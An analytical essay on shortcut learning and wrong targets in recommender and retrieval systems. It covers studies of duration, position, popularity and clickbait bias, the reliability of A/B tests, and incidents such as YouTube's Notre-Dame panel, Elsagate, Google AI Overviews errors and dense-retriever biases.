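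Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, counted how often Kuaishou displayed videos of each length over 11 months and found a steady shift towards longer videos. They withhold the absolute numbers for confidentiality. They attribute the shift to the platform's goal of maximising watch time and to a feedback loop in which models train on a log already full of long videos. The counts alone cannot rule out another cause, such as creators uploading longer videos.

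It is also unclear how much the drift harmed viewers. Quan and colleagues found that the last video people watch before leaving WeChat's service tends to be longer than the others, and took this as a sign of fatigue. But a person who leaves at a random moment is more likely to be watching a long video than a short one, so the pattern would appear even if long videos didn't tire anyone.

Zhan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has four variables: the user, the video, its length and the watch time. The user and the video affect watch time through interest. Length affects it directly, since the longer of two equally interesting videos will hold people for longer. The engineers want to keep this effect because it is real. Length also affects which videos the system displays, and this is the arrow they want to remove. The standard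 method for removing it, called backdoor adjustment, gives

expected watch time = Σ P(d) × E[W | U, V, d]

where W is watch time, U the user, V the video and d a length. The sum runs over all lengths and weights each by how common it is. In practice a video has only one length, so the engineers use an estimate for the video's own length group instead of the full average.

To get that estimate, they sort the training records into equal-sized groups by video length, replace each watch time with its percentile within its group, and train a single model to predict the percentile. For each candidate video, the system predicts a percentile for the viewer and converts it back into seconds using the watch times in that video's group.

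Suppose a viewer watches two videos, with these invented figures:

| | 10-second video | 60-second video |
|---|---|---|
| Time watched | 9 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Percentile among videos of similar length | 80th | 50th |

If a user watches 9 seconds of a 10-second video and 15 seconds of a 60-second video, a model trained on seconds watched learns that the 60-second video did better. Training on watch-time percentiles among videos of similar length reverses the result, because 9 seconds is high for a 10-second video and 15 seconds is ordinary for a 60-second one.

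Now suppose the system has to rank the two videos for another viewer with the same tastes. The corrected model predicts the 80th percentile for the short video and the 50th for the long one, then converts these to watch times of 9 and 15 seconds. Kuaishou ranks by predicted watch time, so the long video still comes first. The short video would overtake it only if the long video's predicted percentile fell so low that it converted to less than 9 seconds for a 60-second video. The correction improves the model's estimate of interest, but the target, watch time, still favors longer videos. Much of the 11-month drift may therefore have come from a wrong target, which the correction doesn't change.

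Kuaishou tested the method live for 24 hours on 5 per cent of its users, or more than 15 million people. Watch time rose by 0.746 per cent compared with a model that predicted seconds directly. A typical improvement to Kuaishou's algorithm adds about 0.1 per cent. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. An older method, which the team adapted from YouTube, raised watch time by only 0.184 per cent but raised likes by 1.012 per cent, more than the paper attributes to chance. If likes better indicate whether people were glad to have watched, the method Kuaishou adopted was not clearly better.

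Zhan and colleagues did not report the lengths of the videos shown in the live test, so we cannot tell whether the drift slowed. Their offline results also raise doubts about how much of the gain came from correcting for length. Switching from seconds to percentiles while keeping videos of all lengths in one group produced more than half of the total improvement in ranking accuracy, and separating the videos by length produced the rest.

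Video length can bias a model in the opposite direction if the training label is different. Short videos are easier to finish, so a model trained on completed views may favour them. *Addressing Confounding Feature Issue for Causal Recommendation* (2022) uses higher scores for short videos as its example of a shortcut.

### Viewers who might have watched for longer

The percentile method has a related weakness. Anyone who finishes a 10-second video gets a top percentile, because nobody can watch more of it without replaying it. In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that viewers on Kuaishou and WeChat who finished a long video were more likely to like or forward it than those who finished a short one. Finishing a short video is therefore weaker evidence of interest.

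Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the counterfactual watch time, which is how long a person would have watched if the video had been long enough. The recorded time is the smaller of the counterfactual time and the video's length. If a viewer leaves a 60-second video after 40 seconds, the counterfactual time is 40 seconds. If the viewer finishes a 10-second video, we know only that the counterfactual time is at least 10 seconds. They borrow statistical methods from medical researchers, who have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

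To convert time into interest, the paper assumes that each extra second of a video is worth less to the viewer than the one before, and that the viewer leaves when its value falls to a fixed cost c. This leads to

r = exp(−1 / (c(w + 1)))

where w is the counterfactual watch time in seconds and r is interest on a scale from 0 to 1. With c set at 0.1 for illustration, watching 40 seconds of the longer video gives an interest of 0.78. Finishing the 10-second video gives a minimum of 0.40. During training, the model gets a penalty for any error in the first case, but in the second case mainly for predictions that are too low. It can place the short video well above 0.40 if other evidence suggests that the viewer loved it.

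Earlier corrections for video length sometimes did worse than no correction. On the WeChat data, where viewers finished 45.5 per cent of videos, Kuaishou's percentile method ordered 68.2 per cent of pairs correctly by watch time. Predicting seconds without correction got 69.6 per cent right, and the new method got 71.3 per cent. With a different underlying network, however, the percentile method came first.

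The paper also tests how well each method ranks videos by interest, but this evidence is partly circular. The researchers had no independent record of interest, so they inferred it when a viewer finished a short video or watched a longer one past a fixed number of seconds. This rule treats finishing a five-second video the same as watching for a minute, although the paper argues that finishing a short video is weak evidence of interest.

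In a one-week A/B test on a commercial platform with tens of millions of daily users, average watch time rose by 2.9 per cent, the number of valid views by 2.5 per cent and the click rate by 0.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures and report no likes, shares or survey answers.

### Screen position

People click on what they see first, so an item near the top of a page collects clicks partly because it is near the top. The usual model of this effect splits a click into two parts:

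P(click) = P(seen at position k) × P(relevant to the user)

Suppose 90 per cent of users see the first position and 20 per cent see the eighth. Video A, shown first, gets clicks from 9 per cent of users, and video B, shown eighth, gets clicks from 4 per cent. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who see that position gives a relevance of 10 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, so B should rank higher.

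*PAL* (2019) notes that a simple and widely used correction is to give the model the position as one more input. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues at YouTube (2019) described a more structured version in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*. They added a small separate network that learns how position affects clicks while the main network learns what the user wants. The system combines the two outputs during training and leaves out the effect of position when it ranks new videos. Because the engineers trained both networks together, YouTube did not have to shuffle people's results to measure the effect of position directly.

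This design later became common. It assumes that position affects only whether a user sees an item, as Bendersky (2022) states explicitly in *Revisiting two tower models for unbiased learning to rank*. In a real log, position also carries information about quality, because an earlier ranker put the items it scored highest at the top. The position network may therefore learn some of the effect of item quality.

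The main network can also go wrong. In *Linear-PAL*, Pawar (2026) studied 4.2 million records from Viator, Tripadvisor's site for booking tours and activities. Position alone predicted clicks with an AUC of 0.8066. A state-of-the-art combination of a neural network and decision trees, with access to price, ratings, reviews and many other features, reached only 0.8187. Like the crude script in the CoinRun experiment, a predictor using only the suspected cue achieved nearly all of the model's apparent skill.

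Pawar's alternative is a simple linear model that includes position, the item's features and every combination of the two, with a heavy penalty on large weights. To rank items, the model scores each one as if it were in first place. On the ordinary metric it scored 0.8159, slightly below the deep model, so an engineer relying on that metric would have chosen the deep model. But on a second metric, which aims to measure relevance with position removed, the linear model scored 0.7626 and the deep model 0.6736.

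This does not show that deep networks are always more prone to the fault. The linear model also became a predictor of position at the usual penalty strength, and Pawar reports trying a range of strengths only for that model. A deep network with a similarly strong penalty might have done better. The paper also gives no formula for its relevance metric, and some scores in its discussion differ from those in its results. Pawar reports no live test, and offline gains often vanish in live tests.

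### From position to popularity

*Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes a live test of a position correction at the fashion retailer Zalando. The researchers added a small position network to the model that ranks Zalando's catalogue, trained it on 250 million shopping sessions, and split traffic equally between versions for several weeks. Customer engagement and financial results did not change significantly, but the average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7 per cent, and the share of the catalogue that accounts for the first tenth of all interactions grew by 3.1 per cent.

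Position and popularity form a feedback loop. Suppose two dresses are equally appealing, but 90 per cent of shoppers see the first, which is ranked higher, and 60 per cent see the second. The first gets 50 per cent more clicks, and a model trained on those clicks will keep it on top. Removing the effect of position weakens the loop even if sales stay the same.

Popularity also partly reflects relevance, so the engineers had to limit the correction. In offline tests, a ranker that showed the most popular items found 29 per cent fewer relevant items than Zalando's model, but a random ranker found 50 per cent fewer. When Dzhoha and colleagues let the position network account for more of the clicks, the popularity of the recommended items fell by as much as 14.7 per cent, but estimated relevance also fell, by 2.7 per cent. They chose a setting at which relevance did not change significantly.

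Popularity becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of a user's own tastes and the pattern of popularity then changes. In *Robust Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) found that standard recommenders did well on held-out data when popularity was distributed as it was in training and poorly when it was not. Many existing corrections improved results when the distribution changed but worsened them when it stayed the same.

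Their remedy, PopGo, starts with a companion model whose only inputs are how active each user is and how popular each item is. They then train the main model with the companion's estimates already included in its predictions, so learning what popularity already explains improves those predictions little. This improved results on both kinds of data across four public datasets. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on a live service.

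### Misleading headlines and thumbnails

A headline or thumbnail can get a click that the content does not deserve. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, a team based mainly at the National University of Singapore, tried to correct for this using clicks alone. Their model makes two predictions about an item. The first, a, uses all of its features, and the second, b, uses only what the user can see before clicking. Normally the score would be a × b. The correction subtracts the score that the item would get from its outward appearance alone, which is m × b, where m is the user's average value of a across all items. The result simplifies to

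corrected score = (a − m) × b

Suppose m is 0.5. A clickbait item has a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, and a duller but better item has a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. Their ordinary scores are 0.54 and 0.48, so the clickbait ranks first. Their corrected scores are 0.09 and 0.18, so the order reverses. An attractive headline still raises the score of an item above the user's average, but it lowers the score of an item below it.

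The correction improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 11.1 per cent on data from TikTok and 7.5 per cent on data from a Norwegian news site. Removing headlines and captions from the model usually made its recommendations worse, because that text also contains accurate information about the content. Training only on clicks that ended in a "like" also made recommendations worse on TikTok, where such clicks were scarce.

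The study was entirely offline. It used TikTok captions and news headlines, so it does not show whether the method works on thumbnails. The definition of a "like" was loose. On TikTok it included finishing the video, which is easier when the video is short, and on the news site it meant spending more than 30 seconds on the page. Over 60 per cent of the TikTok items got fewer than one "like" for every two clicks, but users who clicked without a "like" were not necessarily disappointed.

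Clickbait also differs from the other faults because the problem lies in using clicks as the target. Headlines do cause clicks, so a model is right to rely on them to predict clicks. The correction is meant to repair the target without measuring what people thought of the content. It assumes that whatever appearance alone contributes to a click has no value.

### Faults that engineers introduce

Engineers can also create a misleading cue themselves when they remove an input from a model. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, all at the advertising company Criteo, show how this happens. Suppose a site has two adverts and two equally large groups of customers, with these invented click rates:

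| | Frequent buyers | Occasional buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Advert A | 12% | 1% |
| Advert B | 10% | 4% |

A ranker that uses each customer's group as a feature shows item A to nearly all frequent buyers and item B to nearly all occasional ones. The engineers then decide that the group feature is not worth maintaining and train a simpler model without it. In the log, A has a click rate of about 12 per cent and B about 4 per cent, largely because frequent buyers click more. Without the group feature, the new model attributes the difference to the items, so it shows A to everyone and gets a click rate of 6.5 per cent. Showing B to everyone would have got 7 per cent.

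In a simulation, the fault disappeared after a day, once the new model could train on a log it had produced. But many companies train both versions in an A/B test on their combined log. The version without the feature then keeps learning from displays that the other version chose, and in the simulation its handicap lasted as long as the test. Giving each version its own log solved the problem but left each with less data. The same fault can arise when separate teams use different inputs for a model that predicts clicks and one that predicts sales.

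An A/B test of removing a suspected shortcut can therefore make the feature look more useful than it is. Merkov and colleagues do not measure the size of this effect on a real platform. It may have affected the live tests on video length, since Zhao and colleagues trained both versions on the same log, and Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on a shared day of data beforehand. Neither team was removing an input, so it is hard to say whether the effect helped or hurt the new methods' results.

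### How far to trust the live tests

The A/B tests at Meituan and Kuaishou and the one by Zhao and colleagues all favoured the new model, probably in part because companies have little reason to write up a correction that failed. If two models were equal, a difference as large as the one in Meituan's second test would still occur by chance about once in 57 tests, and a large platform may run far more tests than that.

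Lucky results can also accumulate before any live test begins. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes and tries changes to a recommender. The system completed 1,586 evaluations, and the paper reports live outcomes for candidates in nine launch reviews. The developers found that a change sometimes won through noise and became the new baseline, creating apparent progress that later runs could not reproduce. Human teams that keep whatever scores best face the same risk.

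Live tests are also scarce. *FORTE* (2026), which describes a system for removing unneeded features from ranking models, names limited A/B capacity as the main obstacle. The system therefore perturbs individual features every day and measures how much the model depends on each. Looking for shortcuts this way takes few resources, but it can't identify them without human judgement, because the model may depend heavily on both shortcuts and legitimate cues.

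The tests were short compared with the problems they were meant to fix. Kuaishou's drift developed over 11 months, but its test lasted one day. In that time creators could not respond to the new ranking, and the new model had little chance to train on data produced by its own rankings. Even a week-long test can miss that a correction stops working once creators learn what it rewards, or that it slowly weakens a feedback loop. Zalando's test ran longer and measured popularity as well as sales, so it could detect a benefit that would not have shown up in engagement figures alone.

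The choice of outcome matters more than the length of the test. A rise in conversions or watch time is reasonable evidence that removing a cue worked, but not that the target was right. Meituan may want conversions, but a user who opens a service because of a well-chosen message may still regret it. On Kuaishou, a better predictor of watch time could give people more of what they enjoy or just keep them watching longer. It would have been easier to tell which happened if the study had reported the lengths of the videos shown and asked some viewers in each group whether they were glad they had watched them.

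## Incident reports of content matched on surface features

Engineers at Meituan, Kuaishou and Zalando could rebuild their models and compare versions on live traffic, but outsiders usually learn of a matching fault only when a system displays something absurd. Several well-documented cases come from systems that attach content to a video, a search query or an artist's page, which is a simpler task than ranking a personal feed.

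### The Notre-Dame panel

On 15 April 2019, while Notre-Dame cathedral was burning, the journalist Joshua Benton opened France24's live stream on YouTube and saw a grey box beneath it containing an encyclopaedia excerpt about the September 11 attacks. Benton's report for Nieman Lab (2019) describes the same box under streams from CBS News and NBC News. YouTube had announced these panels a year earlier, to put reliable background next to videos on subjects that attract conspiracy theories. Officials initially suggested that the fire was linked to renovation work, so the panel hinted at terrorism for which nobody had evidence. The news agency AFP reported in *YouTube accidentally links Notre-Dame fire to 9/11 attacks* (2019) that only users in the United States and South Korea could see such panels at the time.

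BuzzFeed News found that the panels disappeared one by one after several minutes, and Benton reported a fix less than an hour after first noticing the problem. YouTube disabled the panels for streams of the fire and said that "our systems sometimes make the wrong call", but it did not name the cue that triggered them. Fortune (2019) reported as fact that the software had mistaken the smoke for footage from 2001, although the YouTube statement it quoted does not mention smoke. Axios' *YouTube's bogus Notre Dame-9/11 connection* (2019) offered two guesses: similar images of burning buildings, or conspiracy talk in the viewers' comments.

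Earlier errors help narrow down the cause a little. In the ten weeks before the fire, viewers had posted screenshots of the September 11 panel under a fire in San Francisco, a rocket launch, film of New York from 1976 and a stream of calming study music. Smoke could explain the first two, and the 1976 film may have shown the towers, but neither would explain the music. Comments could explain all four, but this is weak evidence because comments can contain almost anything. An engineer with access to the model could have settled the question by running the same streams with the comments removed and then with the smoke masked.

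YouTube removed the Notre-Dame panels within the hour, but the screenshots show that the fault was already there more than two months earlier, when anyone collecting complaints could have seen it.

Better matching would not have fixed every problem with the panels. Mike Caulfield, quoted by Nieman Lab, objected that they linked to an article on the attacks rather than one debunking the conspiracy theories, so viewers had to guess why the panels were there. His objection is to the target, so it applies even when the video really is about September 11.

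### Children's videos with familiar characters

In 2017 the press reported that YouTube was showing small children videos in which Spider-Man, Peppa Pig or Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* appeared in violent or sexual scenes. Members of a Reddit forum had been collecting examples, and the affair became known as Elsagate. YouTube should have shown children only suitable videos, but these probably reached them because of their character names, tags and innocent-looking thumbnails, which the uploaders had copied from ordinary cartoons.

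Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, measured how well such cues indicate what a video contains. Three people labelled each video, and 929 of the 4,797 videos in the final set were disturbing. Among the Elsagate-related videos with "spiderman" in the title, 82.6 per cent were disturbing, but this figure mostly reflects how the researchers found the videos, using search terms from the forum.

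They also built a detector, a neural network that used the title, tags, thumbnail and viewing statistics to sort videos into four classes with 64.0 per cent accuracy. The thumbnail alone gave 63.6 per cent and the title alone 45.9 per cent. A simpler version that only separated appropriate from inappropriate videos reached 84.3 per cent, but labelling every video appropriate would have scored 71.9 per cent. A recommender that relied on the same cues would have had little basis for distinguishing a real cartoon from a disturbing copy.

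To estimate how often a child would come across such a video, Papadamou and colleagues simulated a toddler who picks a search result at random and then follows random recommendations for ten steps. The detector flagged at least one video in 3.5 per cent of the walks that started from Elsagate search terms with the offensive words removed, and in 1.3 per cent of those that started from other children's search terms. Most flagged videos appeared at the first step.

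The paper calls such an encounter "likely", which is a strong word for 3.5 per cent, but the true figure may well be higher. The detector flagged 338 videos across all the walks, and a manual check found that 84.6 per cent of them, or about 286, were disturbing. The researchers also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that the detector had passed and found that 1.6 per cent were disturbing. At that rate, the detector missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, or ten for every one it caught. Only about five videos in the sample were disturbing, so this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but the detector almost certainly missed more than it caught.

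The recommendations are consistent with matching on characters and tags. In the Elsagate-related data, only 3.3 per cent of the recommendations attached to a flagged video led to another flagged video, and the rest led to videos the detector had passed. If YouTube had been grouping videos by how disturbing they were, flagged videos would probably have led to each other more often, though the detector's misses make this less certain.

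A wrong target would explain the case almost as well. A toddler who sees Spider-Man will probably click and keep watching, so a system that predicted viewing time perfectly and optimised for it might have recommended the same videos. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what YouTube's model predicted for these videos and how long children actually watched, and neither is public.

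Correction was slower than in the Notre-Dame case. On 10 May 2019 the disturbing videos in the sample averaged 942 days old, but only 20.5 per cent had gone offline. Enforcement does not explain all of those disappearances, because 9.65 per cent of the suitable videos had gone offline too. Papadamou and colleagues suggest that YouTube relied heavily on users to report videos and on staff to inspect them, which does not scale. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) revisited the channels in mid-2021 and found that only about 5 per cent of the accounts with reported disturbing videos had no public videos left.

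### Jokes and namesakes in AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google gave everyone in the United States AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the search results. Within about two weeks, users were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on pizza. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of this advice came from joke comments posted about a decade earlier.

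Google published an unusually specific explanation of errors in its AI Overviews. Almost nobody had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", and few serious pages discussed the question. A satirical article did, and a geological software company had republished it. The advice to put glue on pizza came from a discussion forum.

The match was correct in a sense, because the article was about eating rocks, but the system also needed some sign that the writer meant it. Common questions have many serious pages competing to answer them, so a relevant, highly ranked page is usually sincere. When only a joker has answered a question, relevance is no longer evidence of sincerity. Relevance was therefore a shortcut that worked for common questions and failed for unusual ones, which also explains why testing missed the fault. Before launch, Google had tested the system with deliberate attacks,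 samples of typical queries and a share of live traffic, and for typical queries the relevant pages are usually sincere.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including improving its detection of nonsensical queries, limiting satire and humour as sources, and restricting the use of forum posts where they could mislead. The company gave no error rate from before or after the changes. It said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview had produced content that broke its policies, but those policies concern harmful content, which a wrong answer does not necessarily contain. In a 2026 test by the AI company Oumi, described by The Decoder, about one answer in ten was wrong. That rate is roughly 700,000 times Google's figure, mainly because the two measure different things.

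Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. With an older version of Google's Gemini model, the links failed to fully support 37 per cent of the correct answers. With Gemini 3, that share rose to 56 per cent, even though more answers were correct. A company that tracked only accuracy would have missed that the answers had become harder for readers to check.

A more harmful error came to light in December 2025. An AI Overview falsely described Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac learned of it when a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled a concert. The First Nation later apologised for the cancellation. It is unknown how long the summary had been appearing before anyone told him. According to CKOM, MacIsaac has said the false claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the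 same last name. If so, the system matched on the surname rather than the person. Google said at the time that it uses such mistakes to improve its summaries. MacIsaac sued in February 2026 for $1.5 million, and as of May no court had tested his allegations.

### Songs on the wrong artist's page

Names caused a similar problem on Spotify. In July 2025 a new song appeared on the page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989. The owner of the label that manages the page told 404 Media that any fan would know the song was not Foley's (*Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission*). Spotify alerted the distributor, and the song was removed (company statement in Hot Press). That autumn the band Here We Go Magic, which had released nothing since 2015, also appeared to have a new single. Its singer learned of it from Instagram messages. Spotify agreed to remove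 the song from the band's page after a reporter asked (Michigan Public, *Your favorite band has a new single?*, 2025).

Musicians release music on Spotify through distributors, which often pass songs on without checking who sent them. A song can therefore land on the wrong artist's page because someone mixed up the details, because two artists share a name, or because an impostor entered a famous artist's name. Music Week's *Amid concerns about AI fakes, Spotify trials Artist Profile Protection feature* quotes Spotify's own account of these gaps. These errors can occur without a model that learned a bad cue from data, so the case is not shortcut learning. It has the same weakness, though, because an easily copied name stands in for an identity that nobody checked.

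Besides taking down individual songs, Spotify began testing a feature in March 2026 that lets artists approve releases before they appear. Platformer's *Spotify takes on its doppelgänger problem* reports that a release without approval does not reach the artist's page, statistics or listeners' recommendations. Artists also get a private code that approves their own releases automatically. The code is much harder to fake than a name because only the artist's team holds it. However, artists who forget to respond may block their own music, and the feature does little for an inactive band whose members no longer watch for new releases.

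### Why incidents give no rate

Outsiders reported all of these cases: a journalist, forum members, people playing with a search engine, a concert organiser, a record label and fans. They noticed because the errors were obvious. A slightly irrelevant panel or a mediocre song under the right name would probably have drawn no complaint, so the known incidents are skewed towards the absurd, and their number is a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. Some reports are also fake. Google says people widely shared faked screenshots of overviews that never appeared, including supposed advice on leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

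The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, gathers press reports of the MacIsaac error and classifies it as unintentional and as arising after deployment, but does not establish its cause. To establish that the surname was responsible, someone would have to change it in the source articles and run the query again. Researchers can do this with open models that perform the same kind of matching, but not with Google's system.

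### How an embedding match works

Many search and recommendation systems find candidates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often 768 long, that a neural network produces from text. The system computes one list for the query and one for each passage, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the products. This sum, called the dot product, is the match score, and the system returns the passages with the highest scores. It can search millions of passages quickly because it can compute their embeddings in advance.

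A whole passage has to fit into one list. Some networks produce a list for each word and take the average. If q is the query's list and v₁ to vₙ are the lists for the n parts of a passage, then

score = q · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n = (q·v₁ + q·v₂ + … + q·vₙ)/n

The score of the average equals the average of the parts' scores, so every part unrelated to the query lowers it. Suppose the parts are whole sentences and someone asks who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. Using invented figures, a sentence that names the game and its publisher scores 10, a sentence that names only the game scores 8, and an unrelated sentence scores 0. A passage with the answer and eight unrelated sentences averages about 1.1. A passage of three sentences that name only the game averages 8, so it ranks much higher even though it doesn't contain the answer.

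In real networks, the list for each word also depends on the words around it. Some networks use the list of a special token, which the network has learned to use as a summary, instead of an average. But that list has the same fixed size, so information about one sentence has to share that space with information about the rest of the passage.

### Short, early and literal

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models behave like the toy example. They took facts that annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles, turned them into questions, and built pairs of passages that differed in one respect. Each test used 250 pairs. To test position, for instance, they used the same sentences in both passages but moved the one with the answer from the beginning to later in the passage.

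The models consistently scored a lone answer sentence higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. They also favoured passages where the answer came early, and passages that repeated the name in the question or spelled it the same way. For a question about "Seyhun", a passage about "Seyhun" scored higher than an otherwise identical one about "Houshang Seyhoun", the same man. Most models did score passages higher if they contained the answer, but usually less consistently than they favoured short passages or early answers. Contriever, a model trained without human relevance labels, had a slight tendency to score passages containing the answer lower.

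Averaging cannot explain the effect of position, because an average ignores order. Earlier work cited by Fayyaz and colleagues found that this position bias arises during the first stage of training and gets worse with further training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant.

The next test combined the biases. In each pair, one passage repeated the name but left out the answer, while the other contained the answer between unrelated sentences. For example, a line about Ubisoft publishing *Assassin's Creed Unity* appeared in the middle of text about a Nigerian town. Random choice would pick the passage with the answer half the time. Dragon+, one of the better models, picked it in 3 of 250 cases, and the best of the eight models picked it in 20. On an ordinary benchmark, Dragon+ had placed the right passage in its top ten, out of 2.7 million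 passages, for roughly three in four questions.

One of the eight systems, ColBERT, compares the query with a passage word by word instead of compressing the passage into a single list of numbers. It found the answer in only 7.6 per cent of the pairs, so compression cannot be the whole explanation. A passage that repeats the name closely matches most words in the question, however the system adds up the matches.

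Real encyclopaedia articles don't insert text about a video game into text about a Nigerian town, so these figures are a worst case and don't give an error rate for ordinary searches. They are more relevant when someone has a motive to write text that the retriever will rank highly. When the researchers inserted a false answer into the misleading passages, the retrievers ranked the false version above the true one every time. Language models given the false version then answered questions 34 per cent worse than they did with no passage at all. This resembles the glue and rocks incidents, though no public evidence shows that Google's retrieval failed for the same reason.

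### Retrievers that rank machine-written text higher

Researchers have found that many retrievers rank a machine-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) develops one explanation, which is that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, or text that a language model can easily predict. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human writing.

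Two studies from 2026 locate the cause in training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, mixed human passages with machine rewrites of them and tested Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO. These are the shares of 7,830 questions for which each version of the right passage came first:

| | Human version first | Machine version first |
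|---|---|---|
| Before MS MARCO | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| After MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |

Training made the model better at finding the right passage and reversed its preference between the two versions. Other models without this training preferred one version on one dataset and the other version on another. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the retrievers' own networks and found that it agreed with relevance barely better than chance, which weakens the older explanation.

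Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 pairings of retriever and dataset, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. The machine-written passages were often shorter, so the retrievers' bias towards brevity could have contributed, but the preference persisted when the researchers made these passages longer than the human-written ones.

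Their explanation starts with how a retriever learns. In training it receives a query, a passage that people marked as relevant and some other passages, and it adjusts its lists so that the relevant one scores higher. In MS MARCO the relevant passages also tend to be more fluent and to use slightly more specific words than the rest. Anything that helps to tell the two groups apart can enter the score, which becomes roughly

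score = match in meaning + bonus for style

Machine-written text differs from human text in a similar way to how relevant passages differ from irrelevant ones, so it scores higher. Fluency, as measured by perplexity, explains only a small part of this effect. Over 57.6 million query-passage pairs, its correlation with the score was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which corresponds to about a thousandth of the variation. The stronger evidence comes from the embeddings, where the average shift from a human passage to its machine rewrite aligns with the average shift from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one much more closely than random directions would.

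Huang and colleagues tried two repairs. The first leaves the trained model unchanged and subtracts the part of every passage's vector that lies along the human-to-machine direction. On five datasets, this cut one retriever's average bias to 10 per cent of its original size and that of the other four to between 48 and 67 per cent. It also worked in 23 of 25 tests on text from a different language model.

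The second repair changes the training data. If every irrelevant passage is one that people had marked as relevant to some other query, the relevant and irrelevant passages are equally polished, and style no longer separates them. On a scale from −1 (only machine-written text in the top five) to 1 (only human text), the average preference shrank from −0.097 with the standard method to −0.023. Huang and colleagues concede that this also changes how hard the training examples are, so style may not be the only thing that changed. The less biased retriever also scored lower on the usual measure of ranking quality, so a team that chose its training method by that measure would have chosen the more biased one.

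## Benchmark scores compared with live tests

On Viator's data, the model that relied more on screen position scored higher on the usual accuracy measure, and among text retrievers the more biased one scored higher on the usual ranking measure. Neither study included a live test, so they don't show how often the model that scores better on logged data does worse with real users. A few companies have measured both logged-data scores and live results for the same models.

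### Netflix's vanishing gains

In the early 2010s, as deep learning transformed image and language research, Netflix's engineers hoped for similar gains in recommendation. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) reports that neural networks did no better than well-tuned simpler models when given only records of who had watched what, but outperformed them once the engineers added other kinds of information. For example, giving one model the exact time of each viewing, instead of sorting times into categories, improved its offline score by more than 30 percentage points.

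Some large offline gains disappeared in A/B tests, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the old one. The article doesn't say how many models failed or by how much, so it is evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Its main explanation is that Netflix wants long-term satisfaction but trains its models on short-term signals such as plays. If a deep model is "given the wrong problem to solve, it will solve it more accurately" than a weaker one would. The earlier two-video example shows how. Video A got more clicks but satisfied 60 viewers per 1,000 displays, compared with 96 for video B. A weak model that can't tell the two apart puts each first half the time and satisfies 78 viewers on average. A model that predicts clicks perfectly always puts A first and satisfies 60.

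Steck and colleagues also blame differences between the training data and live conditions. For example, when the model that used exact times runs live, the current time is always later than any in its training data. Netflix regularly retrains such models so that they never have to extrapolate far, and retraining can fix this problem because it lies in a cue.

Netflix's engineers revised their offline metrics over a series of A/B tests, looking for scores that better predicted live results. They also added some randomness to the recommendations and recorded each title's chance of being shown, which made the training data less dependent on the previous model's choices. With careful design, the initial harm to users was too small to distinguish from noise.

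For the third remedy, which needs no random displays, the engineers also trained the recommender on titles that users had found by search. People who are not shown a title they want may search for it, so these searches supply labels for titles the recommender had overlooked. But Steck and colleagues say it is hard to measure how much this weakens the feedback loop, and engineers have to tune the weight given to the search data. The remedy probably helps well-known titles most, since people rarely search for films they have never heard of.

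With these changes, deep learning eventually brought large improvements both offline and in live tests.

### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

Booking.com, the travel site, measured the mismatch between offline scores and live results. In 2019 Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez presented a paper on about 150 of the company's machine learning models at KDD, a data-mining conference. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reproduces the part that explains the comparison. The researchers compared each new model with one that had already proved its value in a randomised trial. They recorded the change in the offline score and the change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book, in a live trial.

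Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between offline and live gains across 23 pairs of models. The standard formula gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.26. A strong positive correlation among these models is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is quite possible.

The result is also weak evidence about models that nobody would have considered launching. Most of the new models had better offline scores than the models they were tested against, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. For example, if offline and live gains have a correlation of 0.6 across all the models a team builds, but the models it tests live have only a quarter of the spread in offline gains, the correlation among the tested models is about 0.18, which is inside Booking.com's interval. An offline score can therefore be useful for rejecting bad models but much less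 useful for choosing between good ones. The paper's description of offline performance as "just a health check" fits this reading.

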